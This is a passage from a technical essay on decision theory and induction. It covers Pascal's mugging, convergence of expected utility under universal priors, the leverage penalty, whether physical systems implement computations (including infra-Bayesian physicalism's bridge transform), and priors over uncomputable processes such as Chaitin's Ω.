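The same reasoning can reverse Ben's decision. Suppose the full world contains n planners who all reason as he does, and everyone counts equally. Launching would then found n colonies in the full world but waste only one ship in the truncated world. With a colony of 10 billion, a loss of 1,000 lives and odds of 2^230 against the full world, launching is better if n is more than about 2 × 10^62. A universe 2^260 times the size of the observable region would contain that many planners if there were one for every 10^16 regions the size of the observable one.

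If a world's weight is instead a fixed amount of existence that its inhabitants share, as in UDASSA, n makes no difference, because more planners establish more colonies but each settler's share shrinks in proportion.

Both calculations treat the value of a life as independent of what exists elsewhere. Mennen doubts this. Suppose you can save either Alice or Bob, but not both, and a copy of Alice is already on the way to a distant planet. Mennen would count the copy as a reason to save Bob. On this view, what lies beyond the horizon can affect the value of a local act without affecting its consequences.

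### Stakes that grow faster than probabilities shrink

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill a vast number of people. In a later version, the stranger offers to save them. A hypothesis that takes more than 332 bits to describe has a probability small enough to offset stakes of 10^100 people. Offsetting 10^(10^100) people would require a description of more than 3 × 10^100 bits, but a short program can compute 10^(10^100).

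The problem doesn't depend on anyone making a threat, because a universal prior already includes these hypotheses. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that expected utility then fails to converge under three conditions:

- The prior gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits the data.
- Some computable function of an environment's program is always positive and never exceeds the environment's probability.
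- Utility depends on what the environment outputs, and its size is at least that of some unbounded computable function.

To prove this, let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before stopping. De Blanc turns the program that prints B(n) into an environment that fits the data so far and whose utility has absolute value at least B(n). This environment's probability is at least 1/f(n) for some computable function f. Since B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, infinitely many terms of the sum have absolute value at least 1, so the sum can't converge. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

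De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything it will ever perceive. If a program can find perceptions that guarantee a utility above any chosen level, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If a program can also find perceptions that guarantee a utility below any chosen level, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

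Neither theorem covers the colony ship directly, because nobody on Earth perceives the settlers. But the same argument applies if every settler has equal value and the prior weights world programs by length alone, because a program that prints B(n) needs only a fixed amount of extra code to simulate B(n) settlers.

De Blanc considers using fewer hypotheses, a bounded utility or an uncomputable one. The uncomputable example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the perceptions, which is unbounded but, according to the paper, has a finite expectation. This is correct if the i-th program in a list has weight 2^(−i), as in the paper's sample prior, but expected complexity is infinite under the usual 2^(−K) weights.

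### Does charging for time help?

Suppose a world program has l bits and stops after t steps, and its weight is 2^(−l)/t, as in the 2016 variant. If each step can add at most k units of utility, the program contributes at most

(2^(−l)/t) · kt = k · 2^(−l).

The terms 2^(−l) add up to at most one, so the whole sum is at most k. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply here because the second condition fails. A computable lower bound on these weights would give an upper bound on running times, and we could then tell which programs never stop, which no algorithm can do in general.

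Worlds that run forever need a different calculation. Suppose history so far has taken t₀ steps, and the probability that the world reaches a later step t is t₀/t, as in Schmidhuber's forecast for a steady universe. If every step adds the same utility, each doubling of the world's age adds expected utility equal to ln 2, or about 69%, of the utility of the first t₀ steps. Total expected utility still diverges, but slowly. The future's expected utility reaches 1,000 times that of the past after about 1,443 doublings.

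This sum would be finite if the chance of reaching step t fell slightly faster as t grows. If that chance were (t₀/t)^1.1, the whole future would be worth ten times the past.

These results require utility to grow no faster than running time. On a machine with a processor for every cell of space, a civilisation that spreads at a steady speed through static space fills a volume proportional to t³, so its total utility grows as t⁴. Each doubling of elapsed time then adds eight times as much expected utility as the previous doubling.

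The penalty on computation steps also fails if utility can depend on numbers that a program writes out as expressions but never computes. A 300-bit program might print the expression 10^(10^100) in 1,000 steps, which gives it a weight of about 2^(−310). If the agent values that output at 10^(10^100), the program's contribution to expected utility is enormous, because the penalty depends on the steps needed to print the expression and not on the size of the number. This matters for an agent that values scores or messages, but someone who values lives can reply that printing a number doesn't create any people.

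In 2007, Yudkowsky considered a penalty on computing time and memory, and wrote, "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" A time penalty makes the stranger's victims and the settlers improbable in the same way.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed dividing the probability that you are in a unique position to affect N people by about N, because in a world where one person controls the fate of N others, hardly anyone can be that person. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, calls this reduction a leverage penalty.

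Evidence can overcome an ordinary leverage penalty. If about 100 billion humans determine what happens to 10^80 future centuries of life, Yudkowsky puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 10^(−68). Overcoming that penalty takes only 226 bits of evidence, and your eyes send your brain about a million bits per second. But no one could receive enough evidence to believe a stranger's offer to save 10^(10^100) people, even if the stranger tore open the sky. Someone with this prior would also have to reject a well-tested physical theory if it implied that humanity could have that many descendants.

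An agent that assigns a prior probability of 1/N to an offer to save N lives might still act sensibly. Suppose the sky tears open, and this is a billion times likelier if the offer is genuine. The probability then rises to about 10^9/N, so paying saves about a billion lives in expectation, however large N is. Yudkowsky finds it odd to pay while being almost certain that the offer is false, and would prefer to reconsider the prior.

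The leverage penalty also has to be combined with a complexity penalty. Without one, offers to save N people, N + 1 people, N + 2 people and so on would each contribute about one expected life, and their sum would be infinite. Yudkowsky's combined prior gives each world a weight of 2^(−K) and divides that weight among everything in the world, much as UDASSA does.

For the colony ship, suppose the truncated world contains 10^11 people and the full world 10^30, and the two worlds are equally probable. A planner's share of the full world's weight is then 10^19 times smaller than their share of the truncated world's. Memories of Earth can't tell the planner which world they are in, because they are the same in both. The expected number of settlers is therefore about 10^30/10^19 = 10^11, and it would be the same if the colony led to 10^60 people. That is still a strong reason to launch. If people's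 addresses are their birth numbers, however, the planner has equal weight in both worlds, and the expected number is half of 10^30.

Mennen argues that the penalty doesn't guarantee convergence. For every hypothesis with many copies of you and only false offers, there is another with even more copies, many of whom receive genuine offers. Adding these hypotheses in turn is like adding 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 and so on, where the total depends on where you stop. If each experience has limited value, giving all experiences a finite total weight would solve this, whether the weight measures how much an experience exists or how much you care about it. The draft notes *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* raise another doubt. If beings that make no decisions also matter, a hypothesis can include vast numbers of them and only one decision-maker, so it is no coincidence that you are the one deciding.

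### Limiting utility instead

A bounded utility function has a finite expected value under any of these priors. In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Christiano (2022) argues that unbounded utilities conflict so badly with ordinary decision theory that accepting them probably means no longer using probability to represent uncertainty.

The bound creates a new problem for the colony ship. Suppose utility is N/(N + 10^12), where N is the number of people in the whole world. If 10^50 people already live beyond our horizon, adding 10 billion settlers raises utility by about 10^(−78). In a truncated world of 10 billion people, failing to save 1,000 lives lowers it by about 10^(−9). Even if the full world is a billion times more probable, the planners should not launch, because the loss in the truncated world is about 10^69 times the gain in the full one. Applying the bound only to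 the people whom an act affects would avoid this, but the value of an act would then depend on which people we count as affected.

Bounded utility doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to other utility functions and describes an agent that may press a button once, at any step t, for a reward of 1 − 1/t. The agent should press eventually, but waiting one more step always gives a higher reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if utility is continuous, roughly meaning that events in the far future make very little difference. Every continuous utility function on the agent's possible histories is also bounded.

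Their agent must also assign a value to the probability lost by a semimeasure, although it can never observe the end of its own data. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 50% chance that the data stop first. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. If a stop means no further reward, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3. If we instead divide by the remaining probability, as Solomonoff did, the risk disappears and always choosing the risky action is worth 2. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the lost probability usually corresponds to death.

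### Should a prior depend on what someone wants?

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends building a penalty for large stakes into the prior, but accepts that people would still take some long shots and that evidence might overcome the penalty. The usual objection is that wanting something doesn't make it more or less likely. If priors depended on values, two people with the same evidence could disagree about whether the settlers exist only because one of them cares more about large populations.

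No single universal prior could suit everyone. If it gives infinitely many hypotheses positive probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, someone could value the corresponding outcomes at 1/p₁, 1/p₂, 1/p₃ and so on. Every term in their expected utility is then 1, so the sum is infinite.

If the weights measure how much a person cares, they are already part of that person's values, so the objection has little force. If they measure existence, a penalty needs a reason that doesn't depend on the sum it is supposed to fix. Hanson's penalty has one, since few people can be in a unique position to affect many others. Schmidhuber's time penalty rests on his assumption about limited resources, which is weaker support but doesn't involve utility. Raising the exponent from 1 to 1.1 just to make the sum finite would have no independent justification.

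## Which computations does a physical world carry out?

The colony ship is worth launching only if people will live at its destination, but a world program computes cells, fields or particles and doesn't list people. If a mind is a kind of computation, finding the people means working out which computations the physical world carries out. A prior over worlds gives each physical history a weight. To identify the programs running inside a history, we also need a rule that connects physical states to programs, and under a loose enough rule, a rock runs every program.

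### The rock objection

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system carries out every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a table of which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, examines the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation keeps changing the rock, so it never returns to the same physical state. We can call its states in the seven minutes s₁ to s₇. Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B. If we define A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA. We could match any other sequence in the same way.

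Chalmers objects that a real implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that don't arise. If a draught had cooled the rock at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state outside the list, and Putnam's labels don't determine what should follow. The rock also has nothing that corresponds to any states the automaton doesn't enter on a particular run.

Chalmers proves that a rock needs only a clock and a dial to carry out every automaton that takes no input. The clock reliably passes through a series of states, which provide the automaton's steps. The dial stays wherever someone sets it, and its other settings provide the states that the actual run leaves out.

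An automaton that takes inputs is harder for a physical system to carry out, but a system that already gives the right outputs needs only a dial and a record of all its past inputs. For example, one machine might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and a record of all its past inputs, it carries out the second machine's automaton, even though it never checks whether a number is prime.

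Chalmers avoids this result by requiring a separate physical part for each part of the program's state, with the parts affecting one another as the program prescribes. Very few objects have the structure to match a complicated program. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a finite period every open system goes through the sequence of states of an automaton executing a given program. The dispute is then whether responses that a system never has to give can matter to what it is computing. Chalmers mentions a puzzle from Maudlin that suggests they can't. Blocking a connection in an idle part of a conscious system changes how the system would respond in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that this changes its present experience.

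*Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (Stoica, 2023) extends the objection to ordinary computers. It argues that a computer equally carries out different computations under other conventions for reading its states. For example, suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. The gate computes "and" if high means 1, but "or" if high means 0.

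### Bridging rules

UDASSA limits this freedom by counting the length of the program that finds an observer. A program that reads a mind out of a rock has to list the mind's states, so it is no shorter than one that prints them directly.

A similar problem arises in prediction, because the programs in M must print an observer's data, while the laws of physics describe only physical quantities. A bridging rule translates those quantities into what the observer perceives, such as the electric charges in a camera into pixel values. An address therefore has to include this translation as well as a position.

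Physical laws can sometimes be simpler if the bridging rule is more complicated. Suppose a reasoner sees the sequence red, green, green, red repeating. In one world, a lamp changes colour at every second step, and red light looks red. In another, a wheel with four positions turns one notch at each step, and a bridging rule makes positions 1 and 4 look red and positions 2 and 3 look green. Both worlds fit the data. If the prior did not penalise complicated bridging rules, a wheel with enough positions could account for any history, much as Putnam's rock can. If it penalised them too heavily, the reasoner would conclude that the world consists of things exactly like its own perceptions.

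Naturalized induction is the problem of how a reasoner can learn about a world it is part of, without assuming a fixed boundary between itself and its environment. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, propose a solution that doesn't use bridging rules, which they think distort a prior.

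One of their examples is a towel that falls over a robot's camera and turns every pixel black. A program for the robot's data can easily include an exception that changes the constants of nature when all the pixels are black. If the exception takes 15 extra bits, this program starts with 1/33,000 of the weight of ordinary physics, and nothing the robot sees before the towel falls can reduce that ratio. A law of physics with the same exception would have to define this particular camera in terms of particles, which could take millions of bits.

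Bridging rules also favour simulations. Someone who simulates the robot can store its data where a short rule can locate them. If this makes the rule 100 bits shorter and the world programs are equally long, the simulation is 2^100 times as probable as an ordinary world in which the robot has the same experiences.

A defender of M can reply that even a long bridging rule adds only a fixed amount to the bound on M's total error. Kosoy and Appel answer that a complicated hypothesis may increase a practical agent's losses by much more. For example, an agent that gets a reward only for entering the right n-bit password may need about 2^n attempts to find it.

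### Physics and mathematics in one hypothesis

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent knows its own source code and looks for places in the world where that code runs. This requires a general definition of what it means to run a program. Kosoy and Appel build one from two sets, Γ and Φ.

Each element of Γ is a list of answers, one for every program in a finite collection. Most of these lists contain mathematical errors. If one program computes 7 × 9, its answer is 63 in some lists and 42 in others. A program that never stops also gets an answer, which is harmless because no observation could contradict it.

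Φ is the set of possible physical histories. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one may describe the world as a grid of cells and another as a collection of particles.

A hypothesis is a set of joint probability distributions over Γ and Φ. No distribution in the set is more probable than another, and the agent chooses the policy whose worst expected loss over the set is lowest. Like a semimeasure, a member of the set can have a total probability below one, and removing probability from a member always gives another member. Such a set can link physics to mathematics without fixing which mathematical answers are correct. If a screen will display the result of 7 × 9, the hypothesis pairs answer lists that give 63 for 7 × 9 with histories in which the screen shows 63, and lists that give 42 with histories in which it shows 42.

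The agent also needs a prior over hypotheses, which should favour simple ones. The 2021 post doesn't define such a prior, but Kosoy told Filan that one could be built with Solomonoff's construction, using Turing machines that can consult an oracle. The oracle's replies would be uncertain but wouldn't have probabilities.

Under this rule, the world runs a program if the world would look different had the program given a different answer. Taylor suggested much the same rule in an online discussion about whether we can interpret a physical system as simulating any mind we like.

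The bridge transform makes this rule exact. It takes each pair of an answer list and a physical history and adds the set of answer lists that the history leaves open. If every open list gives the same answer for a program, that answer is manifest, and the program counts as running. Nothing in the world depends on the answer if the open lists give different answers. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) gives the example of 7 × 9, which runs if someone enters it into a working calculator or arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

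To calculate the transform of a hypothesis, we consider every possible assignment of probability to triples of an answer list, a set of open lists and a history. An assignment belongs to the transform if it passes two tests:

1. The correct answer list is always among the open ones.
2. Suppose we replace answer lists with others in any way we like, delete the cases where the new list is not open, and then ignore which lists were open. The hypothesis must permit the result.

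The second test expresses the idea that the mathematics could have been different in any way that the physical history doesn't rule out.

### A program with a one-bit output

Suppose there is one program, whose output is 0 or 1, and the physical history also consists of one bit.

In the first world, the physical bit copies the output. The hypothesis contains every distribution over the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), with the output written first. An assignment with output 0, history 0 and both outputs open fails the second test, because replacing the output with 1 gives the pair (1, 0), which the hypothesis excludes. If only 0 is open, the replacement leads to a case that we delete, so the assignment passes, and the program therefore runs.

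In the second world, the physical bit is a fair coin toss, independent of the output. Suppose again that the output is 0 and both outputs are open. Replacing the output with 1 leaves the bit a fair coin toss, which the hypothesis permits, so the assignment passes and the program need not run.

An assignment that allows only the correct output also passes in the second world, because we delete every case with a different output. The transform therefore never rules out that a program is running. Kosoy and Appel want this result because a more detailed description of the world might reveal something small that depends on the program.

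There are cases in between. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest possible probability that the program isn't running is 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the two distributions over histories, one for each output. If the physical bit matches the output 90% of the time, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for one output and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other, so d = 0.8 and the program runs with a probability of at least 80%.

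### Why ordinary probabilities make everything run

Suppose the hypothesis gives each output a probability of one half, and the history is an unrelated fair coin flip. Each of the four pairs then has probability 1/4.

Suppose an assignment has a total probability of one and, with some small probability ε, leaves both outputs open in cases where the output is 0 and the coin shows 0. Changing the output to 1 in these cases would raise the probability of the pair (1, 0) from 1/4 to 1/4 + ε. The hypothesis doesn't permit this, so ε must be zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so the program counts as running in a world that has no connection with it.

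The calculation works for any single probability distribution and any number of programs. The replacement can succeed with a set of distributions, because the set includes some in which the output is certain to be 0 and others in which it is certain to be 1. This is why Kosoy and Appel need uncertainty about what programs print that isn't expressed as probabilities. Other uses of such sets in forecasting don't depend on this argument.

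A program whose output the hypothesis already contains has the same problem. In an example from the discussion under the 2021 post, the universe always counts as running a program that computes 2 + 2.

### An output split between two regions

Suppose the physical history consists of two bits, one in region A and one in region B, with each region beyond the other's cosmological horizon. The bit in A is a fair coin toss. The bit in B matches it if the program's output is 0 and differs if the output is 1. Correlating the bits this way requires a common source in their past, but we leave that source out of the history because the program might otherwise already count as running there.

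| Physical history | If the output is 0 | If the output is 1 | d | Least probability that the program runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Copy that is right 90% of the time | usually 0 | usually 1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Unrelated coin | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Region A alone | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Region B alone | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Regions A and B together | 00 or 11 | 01 or 10 | 1 | 100% |

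The program certainly runs in the whole world, although neither region reveals anything about its output and nobody can ever compare the two bits. The definition doesn't include distance or signal speed. A truncated world that contains only region A therefore leaves out both the events in region B and a computation that belongs to neither region by itself.

If region A's bit comes from a second program instead of a coin, region B's bit alone determines whether the two programs have the same output, but not what either output is.

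The split is closely related to a problem with mixtures that Kosoy and Appel describe. Suppose a physical bit copies a program's output under one hypothesis and reverses it under another. The program runs under both hypotheses. But it need not run under a single hypothesis that mixes the two with equal probability, because the physical bit is then a fair coin toss whatever the output is. In the split example, region A records which relation holds, so the information about the output survives.

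The theory applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately and then averages the results over the prior. Someone who gives the two hypotheses a probability of one half each must therefore conclude that the program runs, while someone who starts with their mixture need not. As in Lang's example, the two people make the same forecasts, but here they disagree about which computations exist, which can affect the decisions of someone who values computations.

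The bridge transform also does not depend on how hard it is to read an answer. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting them. *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (jessicata, 2025) considers a conscious mind run this way. If the encrypted state determines the mind's next thought, the computation is manifest, even if extracting the thought without the key would take 2^128 steps. UDASSA with a speed prior, such as the 2016 variant, could lower that mind's weight by a factor of 2^128 if the shortest way to find it involved breaking the encryption.

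### What happens to the rock?

Chalmers asks what a system would do if its physical state were different, whereas the bridge transform depends on how the world would differ if a program's answer were different. Putnam's rock need not be running the automaton, because if the automaton had followed another sequence, the rock would have been in the same physical states and only our labels for them would have changed.

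The machine that always prints 0 no longer counts as testing for primes either, because its notebook and output would be the same whether or not a number was prime, provided the hypothesis leaves the answer open. The ambiguous gate also becomes less of a problem, because its output voltage settles both the "and" of one reading and the "or" of the other. Both answers can therefore be manifest without conflict over which computation is the real one.

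In other cases, the bridge transform is more permissive than Chalmers. He doesn't count a videotape of someone's life as a cognitive system, because it can play only one sequence. Under the bridge transform, however, the results of the person's mental computations are manifest in the tape if its contents depend on them. The definition doesn't require the world to go through a program's steps, though each step could be a separate program with its own answer. Someone who thinks consciousness requires an active process will find this too permissive.

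Putnam's problem also returns for anything the reasoner already knows. If a hypothesis includes the fact that the automaton goes through ABABABA, every world under that hypothesis makes the fact manifest. This suggests that which computations run depends on who is reasoning about the world. Kosoy and Appel reply that the reasoner is part of the world, so any fact the reasoner has learned has a physical record. They leave open whether this makes manifest facts fully objective. At most, their reply would settle which computations the world as a whole carries out, not which ones the rock does, because the record is in the reasoner's head.

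### Finding yourself without a bridging rule

An agent's source code is a program that takes a history of observations and returns an action. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers two actions its program could return when the input is a red room, raising the left hand or raising the right. Kosoy explained to Filan that if the physical world differs between these cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see the room.

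For a physicalist agent, a computation either runs or doesn't, possibly with some probability, and the number of copies makes no difference. A universe 2^260 times as large may therefore be more likely to contain at least one copy of an observer, but further copies give that observer no extra weight. In UDASSA, by contrast, extra copies and thicker computers can add weight. Kosoy described two servers in separate rooms, then side by side, and finally a single server that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, and saw no clear point at which two copies become one.

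The agent can also treat its own existence as evidence. A theory of evolution that makes the agent's program likely to run gets more weight in its choices. When choosing a policy, the agent can ignore any world that never runs its program.

Kosoy and Appel conclude that their hypotheses incur no complexity penalty for bridging rules. But a hypothesis must still link the agent to the physics. Suppose one program computes the robot's next movement from the laws of physics, and another is the robot's own source code. The physical history depends on the first program's answer. If the hypothesis permits any combination of the two answers, the source code need not be running. It has to be running only if the hypothesis excludes combinations in which the two programs disagree.

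The programs agree as a matter of mathematics, so their agreement isn't an arbitrary choice the way a bridging rule can be. But the hypothesis has to contain this fact without containing the programs' answers, because a program whose answer is already known counts as running everywhere. Nobody has yet defined a universal prior for these hypotheses in enough detail to determine how many bits this takes.

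### Why more computation can never be worse

For a physicalist agent, value depends on which computations run. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules, such an agent might want as many gliders (small moving patterns) as possible. Kosoy and Appel count a part of the grid's history as real if the physical world carries out each application of the rules in it and if it includes the past light cone of every cell it contains. The agent assumes the worst about everything else, so one that values gliders would expect none beyond the edge of a truncated world.

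This approach lets an agent value things it will never observe, such as the colony's settlers. But it has a disturbing consequence, because the bridge transform never rules out that a program is running.

Suppose a computation amounts to someone's torture, and an agent assigns a loss of 10 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. The agent could prevent the only known instance, but the computation might still be running unnoticed. The worst case would remain a loss of 10, so the agent has no reason to act. Now suppose the computation is a happy life, with a loss of 0 if it runs and 10 if it doesn't. The agent can then reduce the worst-case loss from 10 to 0 by making sure the computation runs.

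Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. Whatever losses we assign, the agent behaves as if making more computations manifest never makes things worse. If an agent can have only two experiences, a red room and a green room, having neither must be the worst outcome and having both the best. Death is then the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and the destruction of everything that matters is the worst outcome for any other agent. Creating another world with no causal connection to ours can never be bad. Apart from its cost, founding the colony couldn't be bad either, even if every settler led a miserable life.

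People don't rank outcomes like this, since most can imagine a world that would be worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel think the most plausible explanation is that humans aren't perfect physicalists. Another is that nobody can be certain that death ends experience, so someone who seems to prefer death to suffering may expect an afterlife. The second explanation seems a strained account of why people want to prevent torture, and it makes the preference depend on a belief that many of them don't hold.

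### The 2025 revision

Ogren presents a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. In this version, a computationalist hypothesis assigns probabilities directly to pairs of an answer list and a set of open lists. The correct list must be open, and whenever a hypothesis allows several lists to be open, it must allow each of them to be the correct one. A hypothesis therefore can't assign probability 1 to 7 × 9 being 63 unless something in the world computes the product.

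Ogren calls the original construction the liberal bridge transform and introduces a conservative one. The conservative transform starts with the assignments that pass the original tests and keeps only those in which the physical history leaves as many answer lists open as possible. It then adds whatever these imply when we replace one open answer list with another, and mixtures of the results.

In the world with an unrelated coin, the liberal transform allows the program either to run or not. The conservative transform keeps only the assignments in which both outputs are open, so the program definitely doesn't run. If the physical bit matches the output 90% of the time, the conservative transform gives an 80% probability that the program runs, while the liberal transform gives only a minimum for that probability. Under the conservative transform, the agent in the torture example can reduce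 the loss from 10 to 0 by preventing the computation, provided nothing else in the world depends on the computation's result.

The revision also gives an agent with several copies more ways to value them, whereas the 2021 construction for selfish agents counted only the best-off copy.

The drawback is that more information can now reverse a conclusion. Ogren describes a world with one physical state and a program whose answer is 1 or 2. If the hypothesis permits every combination, the conservative transform implies that physics definitely has no connection with the program. If we then learn that the answer is 1, the program counts as running, which the earlier result excluded. Under the liberal transform, a narrower hypothesis never adds a possibility that a broader one ruled out.

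The split output has the same problem when physical detail is missing. If a description covers only region A, the conservative transform implies that the program definitely doesn't run, but adding region B shows that it does. An astronomer who leaves out everything beyond the horizon could therefore be certain of something false, even if every statement about the visible region is correct. The liberal transform would have left undecided whether the program runs.

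In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered keeping only these extreme assignments. They called this an easy way to avoid monotonicity and expected it to interfere with learning. We still don't know whether it does, because the theory has no proven bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns which hypothesis is true. Ogren considers the lack of such bounds the largest remaining gap and also hopes for a short list of requirements that only one bridge transform can satisfy.

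The original theory also dealt only with classical physical histories. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extends it to quantum worlds and interprets quantum mechanics in terms of which computations a world carries out. Several of the proofs rely on the monotonicity principle, so Ogren suggests re-examining quantum mechanics with the conservative transform.

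## What if some physical process cannot be computed?

The priors in the earlier sections contain only hypotheses that a program can compute, with coin flips supplying any randomness. Solomonoff's error bound also requires a source with computable probabilities. If some physical process had no computable probabilities, none of these priors would include it.

### Random bits and halting answers

The forum post *An additional problem with Solomonoff induction* compares two imaginary boxes. One produces truly random bits, and the other is a halting oracle, which tells whether any program will ever stop. No program can do what either box does. The post argues that Solomonoff induction therefore can't reliably distinguish them, even though quantum physics makes the random box plausible and a halting oracle would be "magic".

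Commenters reply that M already handles the random box, because its probabilities are easy to compute even though its results aren't.

M also predicts a halting oracle better than the post suggests. Suppose the oracle goes through a million programs in a fixed order and prints 1 for each program that stops and 0 for each that doesn't. If we know how many of the programs stop, we can reproduce the list by running them all in parallel until that many have stopped, then printing 0 for the rest. The count takes 20 bits to write down, and the length of the list takes about 30 more. M therefore gives the whole list a probability of at least about 2^(−50), ignoring a constant for the code. Always predicting the likelier bit then makes at most about 70 errors in a million answers, plus a constant. As the list grows, its probability still falls towards zero, because M gives a positive probability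 only to infinite sequences that a program can print.

### The halting probability

The digits of the halting probability have no such shortcut. Gregory Chaitin defined this number, Ω, as the probability that a universal machine eventually stops if its program comes from coin flips:

Ω = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all programs p that stop.

Suppose only three programs stop on a toy machine: 10 after five steps, 110 after a thousand and 111 after a million. If we run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that have stopped, our estimate in binary is 0.010, then 0.011, and finally 0.100 (one half). The estimate only rises, but some of its digits change from 1 back to 0.

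A monotone machine can't erase anything, so it can't print a digit until the digit is certain to be final. On a universal machine, the first n digits of Ω have no program much shorter than n bits, and M gives them a probability of about 2^(−n), as it does to the results of n coin flips. The forum post is therefore right about a box that prints Ω, because M can't be used to distinguish that box from one that prints random digits.

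The first 20 digits of Ω are enough to work out which programs of up to 20 bits eventually stop. We run all programs until the weights of those that have stopped add up to at least the number formed by those 20 digits. Any program of 20 bits or fewer that has not stopped by then never will, because its weight of at least 2^(−20) would make the total larger than Ω.

### Machines that may revise their output

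The paper that introduced Schmidhuber's speed prior also defined priors larger than M, using machines that may change what they have already printed. An enumerable output machine may replace its output only with something later in alphabetical order, as in 010, 011, 100. A general machine may change its output freely. On either machine, a program describes a sequence if each digit eventually stops changing, even if nobody can tell when.

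A single finite program on an enumerable output machine prints all of Ω. Adding about 30 bits to say where to stop makes it print just the first million digits. Schmidhuber also constructs strings that need about n bits on an enumerable output machine but only about log n bits on a more powerful general machine. He uses a number like Ω, but defined for enumerable output machines. Its first n digits are enough to find a string that no program shorter than about n bits can print on such a machine.

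Feeding coin flips to these machines gives two new priors, M_E and M_G. Each prior's probability for x is the chance that the machine's output settles on a sequence starting with x. M_G dominates M_E, and M_E dominates M, but neither relation holds in reverse. The probability of the first million digits of Ω is nearly 2^(1,000,000) times as large under M_E as under M.

| Prior | Changes the machine may make to its output | Program length for n digits of Ω | What a computer can do |
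|---|---|---|---|
| S | None | about n | Calculate the prior to any accuracy |
| M | None | about n | Approach it from below |
| M_E | Only to something later in alphabetical order | about log n | Approach it with estimates that may rise and fall |
| M_G | Any | about log n | No method approaches it for every string |

### What the larger priors give up

We can approximate M_E(x) by taking the total probability of x and everything after it in alphabetical order, then subtracting the total for everything after the strings that begin with x. A computer can approach both totals from below, but their difference can rise or fall as the two estimates increase. The estimate of M_E(x) eventually settles, but we can't tell when it has.

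M_G doesn't allow even this, because we would have to know which programs settle. Schmidhuber proves that no general machine can decide this for every program, even if it may change its answer any finite number of times. Suppose a machine U could. We could then build a machine T that takes a program and uses U to test whether that program settles when given its own code. T holds its output steady while U's answer is "no" and keeps flipping a digit while it is "yes". When we give T its own code, U's final answer is therefore wrong.

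Schmidhuber's paper includes a proof by Hutter that no prior a computer can approach with settling estimates dominates all others of this kind. Given any such prior, we can divide all strings into blocks, with at least 2n strings in the n-th block. We then define a new prior that gives the least probable string in the n-th block n times its old probability and gives the others none. This uses at most half of each block's old probability, so the new total is still below one. With some care over near-ties, the new estimates also settle. For every n, the new prior gives some string n times its old probability, so the old prior doesn't dominate it.

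Larger priors such as M_E are also harder to test, and Schmidhuber considers them mainly of philosophical interest. Under S, the apparent noise in quantum measurements should come from a short, fast generator that a search could find. Under M_E, the noise could consist of digits of Ω, and he concedes that such a pattern might be undetectable in principle. One of his other examples is a universe whose n-th random-looking bit records whether the n-th program stops. By the counting argument above, M would predict those bits with few errors, so a pattern made of digits of Ω would be much harder to detect.

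A box that answers halting questions is easier to test. Running a program until it stops confirms the answer that it stops, but running a program can only disprove the answer that it never stops. Evidence also accumulates slowly. After a million correct answers, the hypothesis that the box is a real oracle has gained only about 50 bits on the best ordinary program, because that program needs only about 50 bits to reproduce the answers.

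One commenter on the forum post sees no point in including oracles in a prior unless the person using the prior can also compute what the oracles compute. A second commenter replies that if oracle boxes existed, we could use one to predict another.

### Receiving the result of an endless computation

General relativity has solutions in which an observer could have something like a halting oracle. In a Malament-Hogarth spacetime, some event's past light cone contains the whole path of a computer that runs forever by its own clock, and an observer can reach that event in a finite time by their own clock. The computer could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and send a signal if it finds one. If the observer reaches the event without receiving a signal, there is no contradiction.

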